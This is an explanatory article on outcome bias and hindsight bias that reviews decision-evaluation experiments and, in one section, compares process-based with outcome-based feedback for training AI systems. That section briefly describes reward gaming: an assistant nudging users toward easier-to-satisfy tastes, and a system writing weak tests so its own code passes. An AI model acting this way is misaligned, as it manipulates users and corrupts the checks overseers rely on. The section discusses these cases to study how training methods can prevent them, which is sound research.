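# Outcome bias, hindsight bias and process accountability in the evaluation of decisions

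## Judging a decision and judging its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more likely or easier to foresee than it seemed beforehand. Both can affect anyone who reviews a decision after the fact, including courts in malpractice suits and voters at elections. Psychologists have studied the two biases in experiments since the 1970s and have looked for remedies. One possible remedy is process accountability, in which people expect to be judged on how they reached a decision, whatever the result.

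The study of these biases depends on distinguishing the quality of a decision from its outcome. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker could have known at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including the part due to chance. People often call a decision "bad" when they only mean it ended badly. But never having a fire does not make it foolish to have bought fire insurance, or wise to have gone without it.

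### A decision as a bet

Decision analysts, who advise on choices by putting numbers on uncertainty, treat this distinction as basic. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one of them, Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet, so a verdict on it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards called this "a very familiar elementary point". The paper also quotes Antoine Arnauld's logic textbook of 1662 on the common fault of blaming people who acted as wisely as they could for harm that came by chance.

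To judge a bet, one lists each option's possible outcomes, with the probability and value of each. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives the option's expected value, which is the average it would bring over many repetitions.

Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a play by whether it won. The term appears in the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of US transportation officials. According to the guide, successful players regard the correct decision as the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. But the right decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose a player can pay 10 dollars for a one-in-five chance of winning 100. Over five such hands, the player can expect to lose 10 dollars four times and gain 100 once, for a profit of 60. Paying is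 the right decision, even though it loses money four times out of five.

### The bypass case in numbers

In Baron and Hershey's best-known example, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in the other. The reader then rates the decision to operate.

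Considering only length of life, the man can expect 10 more years without surgery. With surgery, he has an 8% chance of dying in the operation and a 92% chance of surviving it, after which he can expect 15 more years.

| Choice | Sum | Expected further years |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × 0 | 13.8 |
| No surgery | 1 × 10 | 10 |

The figure of 13.8 years is an average, so no single patient should expect exactly that. A hundred such men who choose surgery can expect 1,380 further years between them, compared with 1,000 for a hundred who refuse it. The difference is large enough that the risk of dying in the operation would have to reach one in three before the two options were equal.

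It is unclear from the case whether "age 70" is the life expectancy of patients who survive the operation or an average that includes the 8% who die. The table uses the first reading. On the second, surgery gives 15 expected years, compared with 10 without it, which strengthens the argument for surgery.

The figures of 8%, 65 and 70 are the same in both versions of the story, whether the patient lives or dies.

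The sum leaves out things that matter to whether the physician chose well, most obviously pain. Health economists account for pain by counting quality-adjusted life years. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that this measure gives a healthy year the value 1 and death the value 0, then adds up the values over the expected years of life. If a year with this man's chest pain were worth 0.8 of a healthy one (an invented figure), his ten years without surgery would count as 8, and the gap would widen.

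Attitude to risk can be a reason to refuse the operation. Counting years treats the eleventh as worth as much as the first, but a man of 55 with children at school may value the earlier years more. In a follow-up experiment, Baron and Hershey gave people a scale on which a successful operation is worth 100 and death in surgery 0, with ten more years with pain somewhere in between. Surgery has a 92% chance of success, so the gamble is worth 0.92 × 100, or 92. Someone who rates the ten years at 67, roughly their share of fifteen, should have the operation, while someone so reluctant to risk those years that they rate them at 95 should refuse.

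Reasonable people can disagree about this decision, and Baron and Hershey concede that they did not specify how desirable each outcome was to the patient. They chose the 8% figure after a pilot study because it made the choice look difficult. But a reader should still give the decision the same rating in both versions, because a death on the operating table reveals nothing about how much the man valued ten sure years of life.

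### Who knew what

That conclusion holds only because the reader knows everything relevant that the physician knew. This is rare outside an experiment, so Baron and Hershey sort information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it.

Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time of the choice. For example, a physician might have noticed that a patient was frailer than his chart suggests. Judge information is what only the evaluator knows at the time of the evaluation, and the usual example is the result. Joint information is what the decision maker knew when choosing and the evaluator also knows when judging. The actor and the judge may be the same person at different times, as when an investor looks back on a purchase that lost money.

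In the bypass case, the ages, the pain and the 8% risk of death are joint information, known to both the physician and the judge. The result is judge information, known only to the judge. The experimenters deliberately included no actor information, which only the physician would know, so they can call any effect of the result a bias. If the physician had known something more, a death could be a fair clue to what it was, and a lower rating might be sensible.

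### Two routes from a result to a rating

A known result can reach the rating in two ways, which Baron and Hershey set out in a small diagram. Redrawn with the names of the two biases, it looks like this:

```
                     hindsight bias
                 +--> judged probability --+
                 |      of the result      |
                 |                         v
 known result ---+                     rating of
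                 |                    the decision
                 |                         ^
                 +-------------------------+
                       outcome bias
```

On the upper route, the outcome changes the reader's estimate of the odds. A reader who learns that the patient died comes to feel that the risk was always greater than 8%, perhaps nearer 25%. At a 25% risk, surgery offers 0.75 × 15, or 11.25 expected years, only slightly more than the 10 without it. The reader then rates the physician lower, which is reasonable given that estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

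On the lower route, the reader still accepts that the risk was 8% but thinks less of the decision because the man died.

Baron and Hershey wanted to isolate the lower route, in which the outcome directly affects how readers rate the decision, so they stated the probabilities outright and left readers nothing to re-estimate. The method is good, but they admit that a reader may stop believing the stated 8% after learning that the patient died. Some of the effect would then come through the upper route, in which the outcome changes the reader's estimate of the odds. They count that as biased too, provided the reader has no good reason for the disbelief. In everyday reviews nobody specifies the odds in advance, and both routes can operate at once. A reminder of the actual odds should help a reader who has misremembered them, but should do little for one who remembers them correctly and still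 rates the decision lower because of the outcome.

### Rating the steps of an AI system's work

The same problem has appeared more recently in the training of AI systems. A language model works through a long task in steps, each a line of reasoning or an action such as a web search, and step raters score these one at a time. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed raters a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark steps positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of these labels. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*,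 collected 8,509 ratings of agents, which are systems that act through tools such as search engines and command lines. A wrong step by an agent may have effects that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Training on ratings like these is process-based feedback, while outcome-based feedback uses only the final result. One model in Uesato and colleagues' study had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the correct answer, 12. Outcome-based feedback gives that solution full marks, but someone rating the steps can object to the nonsensical one. Rating steps takes human labour, whereas computers can check answers in mathematics and code automatically. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how training on checked results has driven much of the recent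 progress in those fields, while human evaluation grows more expensive as the chains of steps get longer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes how developers therefore also generate step labels automatically or combine automated labels with human ones.

Some researchers also favour process-based feedback because they hope it will reduce an AI system's incentive to game its results by scoring well in ways its designers would not want. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. It could score higher by nudging people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, an action gets no credit for the later change in taste. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method. An overseer scores each action partly by how useful it looks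 for the rest of the task, and the training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The system then has no incentive to write weak tests in its first step so that its own code will pass them in the second. It can still gain by making a single step look better than it is, which Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not solve.

Under this method, the overseer's score must not depend on what the action led to, a condition that bears directly on outcome bias. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a group that builds process-based systems, similarly contrasts training a business adviser to make decisions that look good in hindsight with training one to make decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor. Some step raters do not work in foresight. The raters in Uesato and colleagues' study had the reference solution, and those in Fan and colleagues' could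 read the whole run to its end. But where the rating is blind, meaning that the rater does not know how things turned out, the left-hand side of the diagram is empty.

The rater still has to give a score. In arithmetic, a rater can often check the line itself. An agent's actions are harder to check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the correctness of a single action as unclear and says it must be estimated from eventual outcomes. Uesato and colleagues had earlier observed that a person who scores a step might be evaluating the step itself or deferring to an evaluation of its result. It is reasonable for a rater to look ahead. The 13.8 years in the bypass case is also a forecast, one that gives the 92% and the 8% their proper weights. But a rater could instead picture a single ending, the patient recovering or the patient dead, and score the step as though that ending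 had already happened. Which of these does a rater use when there is no result to see?

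## How a known result changes the rating of a decision

Research on outcome bias begins with the easier case, in which the judge knows the result and has to disregard it. Baron and Hershey ran five such experiments with students, and other researchers have since repeated part of the work with far more people. With one odd exception, they found that people think better of a decision that turned out well, but it is less clear why.

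### Medical decisions

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated the decisions in 15 short medical stories. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions included a reminder to rate the decision itself, "the quality of thinking that went into it". Fourteen of the stories formed seven pairs, and the two stories in each pair differed only in the result. Every student rated both stories, which were placed as far apart as possible.

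| Decision | Average rating, good result | Average rating, bad result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass operation, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Bypass operation, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver operation, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver operation, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choosing between two tests (disease A found) | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
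| Choosing between two tests (disease B found) | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the success higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failure higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably reduced the measured effect.

The last two rows of the table are useful because the question has a right answer. A patient has either disease A or disease B, which are equally likely, and the physician picks one of two imperfect tests to find out which. Test 1 misses 8% of A cases and 20% of B cases, while test 2 misses 14% of A cases and 2% of B cases. Missing A is three times as bad, since surgery always cures A but cures B only a third of the time. Weighted that way, the errors come to 3 × 8 + 20 = 44 for test 1 and 3 × 14 + 2 = 44 for test 2. The tests are equally good, so the correct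 rating is 0. Students gave ratings close to 0 when the operation succeeded and more than a point below 0 when it failed.

The second experiment had 41 students and a wider scale, from −30 to 30. The surgery stories again produced gaps of 4 to 5 points. A new story described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed to start treatment at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, as would 190 of the 950 without it. A woman with a positive X-ray would therefore have a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%, which is still too low for treatment. The physician should not order the X-ray, because neither result would lead to immediate treatment.

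Students, however, preferred the physician who ordered the useless X-ray. They rated that physician 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer, and they rated the physician who rightly skipped it −1.0 and −9.3, respectively. The result changed the ratings by 5.6 and 8.3 points, but the two physicians' ratings differed by about 19. In this case, misunderstanding the decision distorted the ratings more than the result did.

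### Gambles, and the option not taken

Readers of a medical story may suspect that the physician knew something the story leaves out. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles in their third experiment, and told 40 students that a fair roulette wheel decided each one. In one story, a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across the four gambles that characters accepted, ratings averaged 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss. Students rated the decision higher after a win in 60.0% of pairs and lower in 11.9%.

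In other versions the man takes the 200 dollars and then learns what the gamble would have paid. Students rated this choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing but at 9.3 if it would have paid 300 dollars, even though he received 200 dollars either way. Across all such pairs the gap was 5.03 points, about half the gap for gambles people took.

This second effect fits regret theory, an account of choice in which people compare what they got with what they could have had. Physicians seldom learn how a patient would have done without an operation, but an investor can easily follow the price of a share they decided not to buy.

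### People who thought results should not count

After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students they tested whether results should count when rating a decision. Seven said they should not and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated successes higher than failures. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the results, but they had rated successes higher by an average of 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43.

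In the fourth experiment, 29 students rated each decision and also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the figure to choose a doctor. Baron and Hershey told the students that the physician who made the decision never carried out the procedure and had no say in who did, so a bad result was not evidence of clumsy surgery. At the end, students said whether results should count, and Baron and Hershey used only the ratings of those who said no.

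The gaps were smaller this time, at 2.90 points on the 60-point scale for decisions and 3.41 out of 100 for competence. In 62% of pairs the competence ratings were identical. Still, results affected the ratings of people who believed in principle that they shouldn't, and also affected whom those people would trust next. Many of them admitted at the end that results had influenced them, and that they had hardly thought about the matter until they were asked about it.

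### The better decision maker who lost

In the fifth experiment, 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision making imagined that a classmate would make two choices for both of them. Each choice was between two decks of cards, and a red card would win them 20 dollars each. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix nobody knew. Before and after hearing how the classmate did, students said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them, with terms ranging from being paid 5 dollars to paying 5 dollars. Each student read only one version of the story.

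In half the versions, the classmate picks the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. If every mix of red and black was equally likely at the start, a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance that its next card is red from 1/2 to 2/3, and a black card lowers it to 1/3. For the ordinary deck, the chance is always 1/2. The classmate should therefore stay with the mystery deck after a win and switch after a loss. The classmate switches in both cases, which is a mistake only after a win.

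| What the classmate did | Students more willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Most students did not change their minds, and many remarked that everything was luck. Those who did mostly changed in favor of the winner, even when the loser had made the better choice. Only one student who showed this effect gave the result as a reason, writing that the classmate "still beat the odds".

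### Larger samples

An experiment with 20 people cannot give a precise estimate. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, filing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. Each person read only one of four versions, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The versions varied whether the patient or the physician chose the operation and whether it succeeded or failed.

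On the original scale of −3 to 3, physicians' decisions averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Patients' decisions averaged 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such a gap as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. The value of d was 1.10 for physicians' decisions and 0.77 for patients' decisions. For the same stories in 1988, it was 0.53 and 0.21, although the two designs' values are not strictly comparable.

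Ratings of the physician were also almost twice as spread out after a failure as after a success, so the lower average probably reflects a sharp drop among some readers and little change among others.

Part of the increase since 1988 may come from the procedure. Before rating anything, participants had to answer four questions about the story correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this could fix the result in participants' minds and hint that they should use it. They also tested only the bypass case. The 1988 gaps varied widely between stories, and there was no gap for the worthless test, so the d of 1.10 can't be taken as a general measure of outcome bias.

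Most of the participants thought results should count. Asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 means "definitely yes". Their ratings are still biased by the definition used here, because the result adds nothing to what the story already states. But they were following their own standard, whereas most of the Pennsylvania students were breaking theirs. Only 44 participants said that results should not count. They also rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, but with so few people the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Participants answered the question about outcomes after rating the decision, and those who had read about a success gave results slightly more importance, so some may have been justifying a rating they had already given.

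Neither Aiyer and colleagues nor Baron and Hershey included a group who read the story without any result, so the gap in ratings could come from extra credit for successes, extra blame for failures, or both. In the 1988 choice between two equally good tests, students' ratings were near the correct one after a success and well below it after a failure. This weakly suggests extra blame for failures, but the students might have disliked the choice of test 1 anyway.

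*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of survey answers and classic experiments from 2,058 adults in the United States, includes a newer and larger replication. Participants again read about a physician's decision to operate, and each learned either that the operation succeeded or that it failed. They rated the decision 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a failure. About four weeks later, the same people rated the same version again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

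In this version the successful operation was also riskier, with an 8% chance of death compared with 2% for the operation that failed. Someone who judged only the stakes and the odds would have rated the decision to perform the failed operation higher. The 0.78-point gap in favor of the successful operation therefore understates the result's effect on ratings.

### Sound and unsound decisions at a dam

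In *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, Mowen varied a decision's soundness and its result independently to compare how strongly each influences people. He modelled the study's story on floods in Oklahoma in October 1986, when the Army Corps of Engineers held water behind Keystone Dam, hoping the rain would stop. The rain continued, and the Corps had to release so much water that it caused major flooding downstream.

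In Mowen's first study, 85 business students in evening classes imagined living below a dam in Nebraska. The dam's manager could release water early, which would certainly flood 400 homes, or hold it, which would flood no homes if the rain stopped and 600 if it continued. The manager always held the water. The forecast varied, and the students knew the same forecast as the manager.

| Chance that the rain continues | Homes flooded on average if the manager holds | Homes flooded if the manager releases | Holding is |
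|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 200 | 400 | sound |
| 2 in 3 | 400 | 400 | neither better nor worse |
| 4 in 5 | 480 | 400 | unsound |

Readers then learned either that the skies had cleared or that all 600 homes had flooded, including their own. The second study used 109 adults from clubs and church groups in a college town. Early release now flooded 300 homes, so holding the water was clearly sound when the chance of rain was 1 in 3 and clearly unsound when it was 2 in 3. Mowen calculated how much of the variation in people's answers came from the result and how much from the forecast.

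| What people judged | Study 1: result | Study 1: forecast | Study 2: result | Study 2: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 19.2% | no clear effect | 25.2% | 1.2% |
| Competence of the manager | 18.2% | no clear effect | 16.1% | no clear effect |
| What they would have done themselves | 12.9% | 9.8% | 17.6% | 10.6% |

People used the forecast when they said what they would have done in the manager's place (bottom row), but then largely disregarded it when judging the manager. This rules out the simplest explanation for their ratings, that they had overlooked the forecast.

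In the second study, people rated sound and unsound decisions about equally when the weather cleared, and rated the unsound decision lower only after a flood. An organisation that investigates only its failures may therefore miss bad decisions that happened to turn out well. In the first study, the highest rating went to the manager who held the water despite a 4-in-5 chance of rain and avoided a flood. Mowen calls this a "hero effect", though the pattern was weak enough that it may be due to chance.

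The percentages depend on how far Mowen varied each factor. In the second study, a sound decision saved 100 homes on average and an unsound one lost 100, while the result made a difference of 600 homes, including the reader's own, with a bill of about 25,000 dollars. A more reckless manager might have drawn more criticism regardless of the weather, and a neutral observer might have cared less about the flood. The tables show that results can outweigh soundness when the reader has all the relevant facts, but not that they always do.

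### Winners rated below losers

*A reverse outcome bias* (Boles and Messick, 1995) reports an exception to the usual pattern. In two experiments with gambles, people under some conditions rated winners as having decided worse than losers who had made the same choice. They also rated the winners as less satisfied and more regretful.

The explanation is what people compare the result with. A prize is better than nothing but may be worse than what another choice would have brought. In a hypothetical case, someone wins 20 dollars and then watches a neighbour win 100 dollars on the option they turned down. Boles and Messick found that people were more likely to compare their result with that of the other choice when it was certain what that choice would have brought, when somebody else actually received it, and when one result was a gain and the other a loss.

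The finding extends what Baron and Hershey saw with declined gambles, where news of a missed prize lowered the rating of a man who had 200 dollars either way. It gives no reason to think that people can ignore results. The winner and the loser made the same choice with the same information, so a gap between their ratings is a bias whichever of them is rated higher. But the prediction that a good result brings a good rating is too simple when the judge also knows what the alternative would have produced.

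### People who judge others for a living

Students and online volunteers have little practice at evaluating medical decisions. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested 62 doctors in the Netherlands who supervise trainee general practitioners. Each read six cases in which a trainee settles on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never checks for a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers on antibiotics, and in the other the patient gets worse and the clot is found. Each supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

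Supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 on a scale from 1 to 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. Dutch schools and universities use this scale with 6 as the lowest pass, so the same reasoning passed or failed depending on what the patient turned out to have.

Supervisors also wrote comments, and made 31% more critical points after a bad result. Yet 97% of all their points concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so the comments would look like a careful review of the process, with no sign that the result had influenced them. Writing the comments did not reduce the bias either, since supervisors who scored the trainee again afterwards gave practically the same marks.

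The critical comments were correct, since the oversight was real in both versions. The bias was in how hard supervisors looked for errors. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which physicians found twice as many errors in an identical diagnostic process when the diagnosis proved incorrect. Similarly, in the bypass replication, 29 people raised ethical concerns when the surgery the physician chose failed, compared with 16 when it succeeded. Many of them objected that the patient should have made the choice, an objection that applied equally to both versions.

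These cases gave no odds for the two diagnoses. A supervisor who learns about the clot may conclude that it was always the more likely explanation, so the point lost in the rating may reflect both outcome bias and a distorted judgment of probability.

In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to investigations of hospital accidents. They gave 212 people (members of the public, healthcare staff and patient safety experts) three incidents with the causes already established, and varied only the harm to the patient. Average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 for little or no harm to 3.25 for a death. Punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67, out of roughly 800 recommendations in each condition. Experts showed the same tendency to a lesser degree.

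Responsibility is not the same as decision quality, however. Baron and Hershey had avoided the word "responsibility" because there can be good reasons to punish people more when the consequences are worse, such as to set a clear precedent. Some participants in this study may have had that in mind. But although participants blamed staff more for a death, they rated the incident as equally avoidable whatever the harm, at about 4 out of 5.

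### Why results influence the rating

Baron and Hershey suggest that knowing a result draws attention to the arguments it supports. A death in surgery makes the risk of death stand out, even when the judge tries to reconsider the case as it looked beforehand. To test this, they asked students in the second and third experiments to rate how much weight various considerations should get. One was that the operation might kill the patient, which would be worse than living ten more years. The considerations were all equally valid before anyone knew the result, so any change in their weight must come from knowing it.

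The findings were mixed. The weights shifted with the result when a physician had chosen surgery, but did not clearly shift when a patient had chosen the same surgery or in the X-ray story. For gambles, the weights shifted when the person in the story had accepted the gamble but not when they had declined it. Ratings of the decisions changed with the result in all of these cases. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the effect. With about 40 students in each experiment, Baron and Hershey could have missed a small shift in the weights, but they would probably have detected one large enough to explain the whole effect.

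Another possible explanation is that people apply a useful rule too widely. A bad result is often a sign of a bad decision, particularly when an outsider cannot tell what the decision maker knew. Some students in the fourth experiment wrote as if this rule held even in stories that Baron and Hershey had designed to exclude it. The rule would also explain why the first experiment and the 2023 replication both found a larger effect for physicians, who usually know things that an outsider does not. But the effect should then be smallest with a roulette wheel, where there is nothing further to know, and the gambles produced one of the largest gaps. If people are overextending a rule, they pay little attention to whether it fits.

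Another possible explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey connect this with an earlier experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked the number themselves. A belief that some people are lucky could also explain why students in the card experiment preferred to leave their money with a classmate who had won. But nobody tested this directly, and the remarks about luck came from students who thought results should count. We can only guess whether the other students shared the belief without admitting it.

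Aiyer and colleagues also looked for causes of the bias. People who read about a success were more inclined to think that most others would have chosen the operation, and the researchers estimated that this belief accounted for about 15% of the bias. Beliefs about responsibility, or about whether results should count, did not explain any of it. The analysis was exploratory, and because participants answered the question about other people last, they may have decided that the choice was good and then inferred that most people would make it.

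Mowen expected hindsight bias to explain a large part of the effect, because people who had read about the flood would come to believe that rain had always been likely. But when people in his second study said how likely rain had been, their answers depended on the forecast and showed no clear effect of whether it had rained. The same people still rated the manager much lower after a flood. This evidence comes from a single question about a forecast that readers had just seen in print, but it suggests that a result can lower the rating of a decision even when the judge remembers the odds correctly.

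## How a known result changes the odds people think there were

Mowen's readers had a printed forecast to go by, and the flood did not clearly change what they thought the chance of rain had been. Most reviewers have no such figure. A court investigating an accident has to estimate how likely it was while already knowing that it happened. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published experiments on how much this knowledge changes the estimate. Most later research on hindsight bias builds on them.

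### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two clinical cases from a psychotherapist's files.

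Each passage came with four possible results. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which result had really happened. Each group was given a different result, so the sentence was untrue for three of them. All the students then judged from the passage how probable each result had been, with the four figures adding up to 100%.

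Fischhoff ran this test six times, so there were 24 reported results to compare with the estimates of students who had read no ending. In all 24 cases, students who had read that a result happened gave it a higher average probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average (range 3.6 to 23.4). False endings raised the estimates as much as true ones, so the students can't simply have been relying on half-remembered history. Only 2.1% gave the reported result a probability of 100%.

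The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won considered this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly mattered.

Fischhoff also expressed the change in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hearing of a result roughly doubled the odds people gave it on average and at most multiplied them by 3.5, with the largest increases for the least likely results. In the bypass case, doubling the odds would turn an 8% risk of death into about 15%, and the largest factor would turn it into 23%. Surgery would then offer 12.8 or 11.5 expected years instead of 13.8, which weakens the case for it. Both figures are still higher than the 10 years expected without surgery, so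 on years alone the shift shouldn't turn a good decision into a bad one.

A higher estimate can be reasonable. Someone who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four identical wars, and then learns that they also won a fifth, has reason to put their chances above a half. Fischhoff therefore asked questions whose answers should not depend on knowing the result. In a second experiment, 80 students read the passages with an ending and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. In a third, 94 students, only some of whom knew an ending, guessed what students elsewhere who did not know the ending had answered.

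| What students estimated | Cases in which knowing the result raised its probability | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| How probable each result had been | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| What they would have said without the ending | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| What others without the ending had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

Telling students to disregard the ending reduced the effect by less than two points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Students also believed that they would have seen the importance of the telling details in advance, and that other people had seen it. This last error is the harmful one in a review, because a reviewer who overestimates what others could have foreseen will mistake a reasonable decision for a careless one.

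### Repeating the experiments

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, followed it closely with 890 people and found the bias again. The average d was 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. The entry also lists two failed replications. In one of them, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, gave the task to 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference between people who knew the result and people who did not. Their comparisons gave a pooled d of 0.12.

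Researchers have found hindsight bias with many other tasks, so the failures don't show that it is a myth. They do make it unwise to treat Fischhoff's ten points as a constant.

Fischhoff's second experiment may also have made people look less able to set aside a known result than they are. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people who knew the result estimated its probability first with hindsight and then as if in foresight. Their average fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, almost exactly the average for foresight questions overall (49.54%). Answering both questions in turn may have shown them that the answers should differ. Fischhoff's students answered only one, and some of them may have misunderstood what he wanted.

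### Three things called hindsight bias

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) review more than three decades of research and separate three beliefs that psychologists had long measured as if they were one. They summarize these as "I said it would happen" (usually called memory distortion), "It had to happen" (inevitability) and "I knew it would happen" (foreseeability).

Memory distortion is a mistake about one's own earlier forecast, so a researcher needs a record of the forecast to detect it. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the outcomes, such as whether Nixon would meet Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their predictions. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events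 they thought had not. Many events they had rated very unlikely did happen, but hardly anyone remembered being surprised by them.

The same thing happens with plain facts. *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) describes people who estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower, learned that it was 300 metres, and then remembered their estimates as closer to 300 than they had been.

The leading explanation is that people who cannot retrieve an old answer rebuild it from what they know now. New information also makes whatever agrees with it easier to recall. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs cite, people read about a romantic encounter, and some read a version that ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered earlier details of the evening in ways that fitted the ending. Roese and Vohs think this updating of knowledge contributes more to the bias than simply forgetting the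 old answer. Rebuilding would also explain why people who thought harder about the original question, and so remember their answer better, show less bias.

Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, nothing else could have happened. The usual explanation for this belief is that people look for causes. Someone who knows that the British won finds reasons why they won and gives little thought to the facts that pointed the other way. The more coherent the resulting story is, the more inevitable the ending seems. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the wrong turns that someone starting at the entrance might have taken. A surprising result can strengthen the bias, but only if people can explain it.

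The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whom Roese and Vohs also cite, argued that people simplify causes more when they look back than when they look ahead. They can appreciate beforehand that many causes may combine to produce many different results. Once one result has occurred, they focus on it and trace it to one or a few causes, leaving out chance.

On this account, hindsight bias comes from careful thought at least as much as from haste, so a reviewer who spends a week reconstructing an accident may end up more convinced that it was bound to happen.

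Foreseeability is the belief that someone, usually oneself, could have seen the result coming, or did. Roese and Vohs trace it partly to how easily an explanation comes to mind, which people mistake for a sign that the result was predictable. They also attribute it to people's desire to believe that the world is orderly and that they understand it, and to avoid blame.

The evidence on motives is less convincing. If motives were a main cause, the bias should be strongest where people care about the result, but researchers have found that it is larger, on average, for neutral results than for good or bad ones. Motives can also reduce the bias, since a manager whose project has failed has a reason to insist that nobody could have known.

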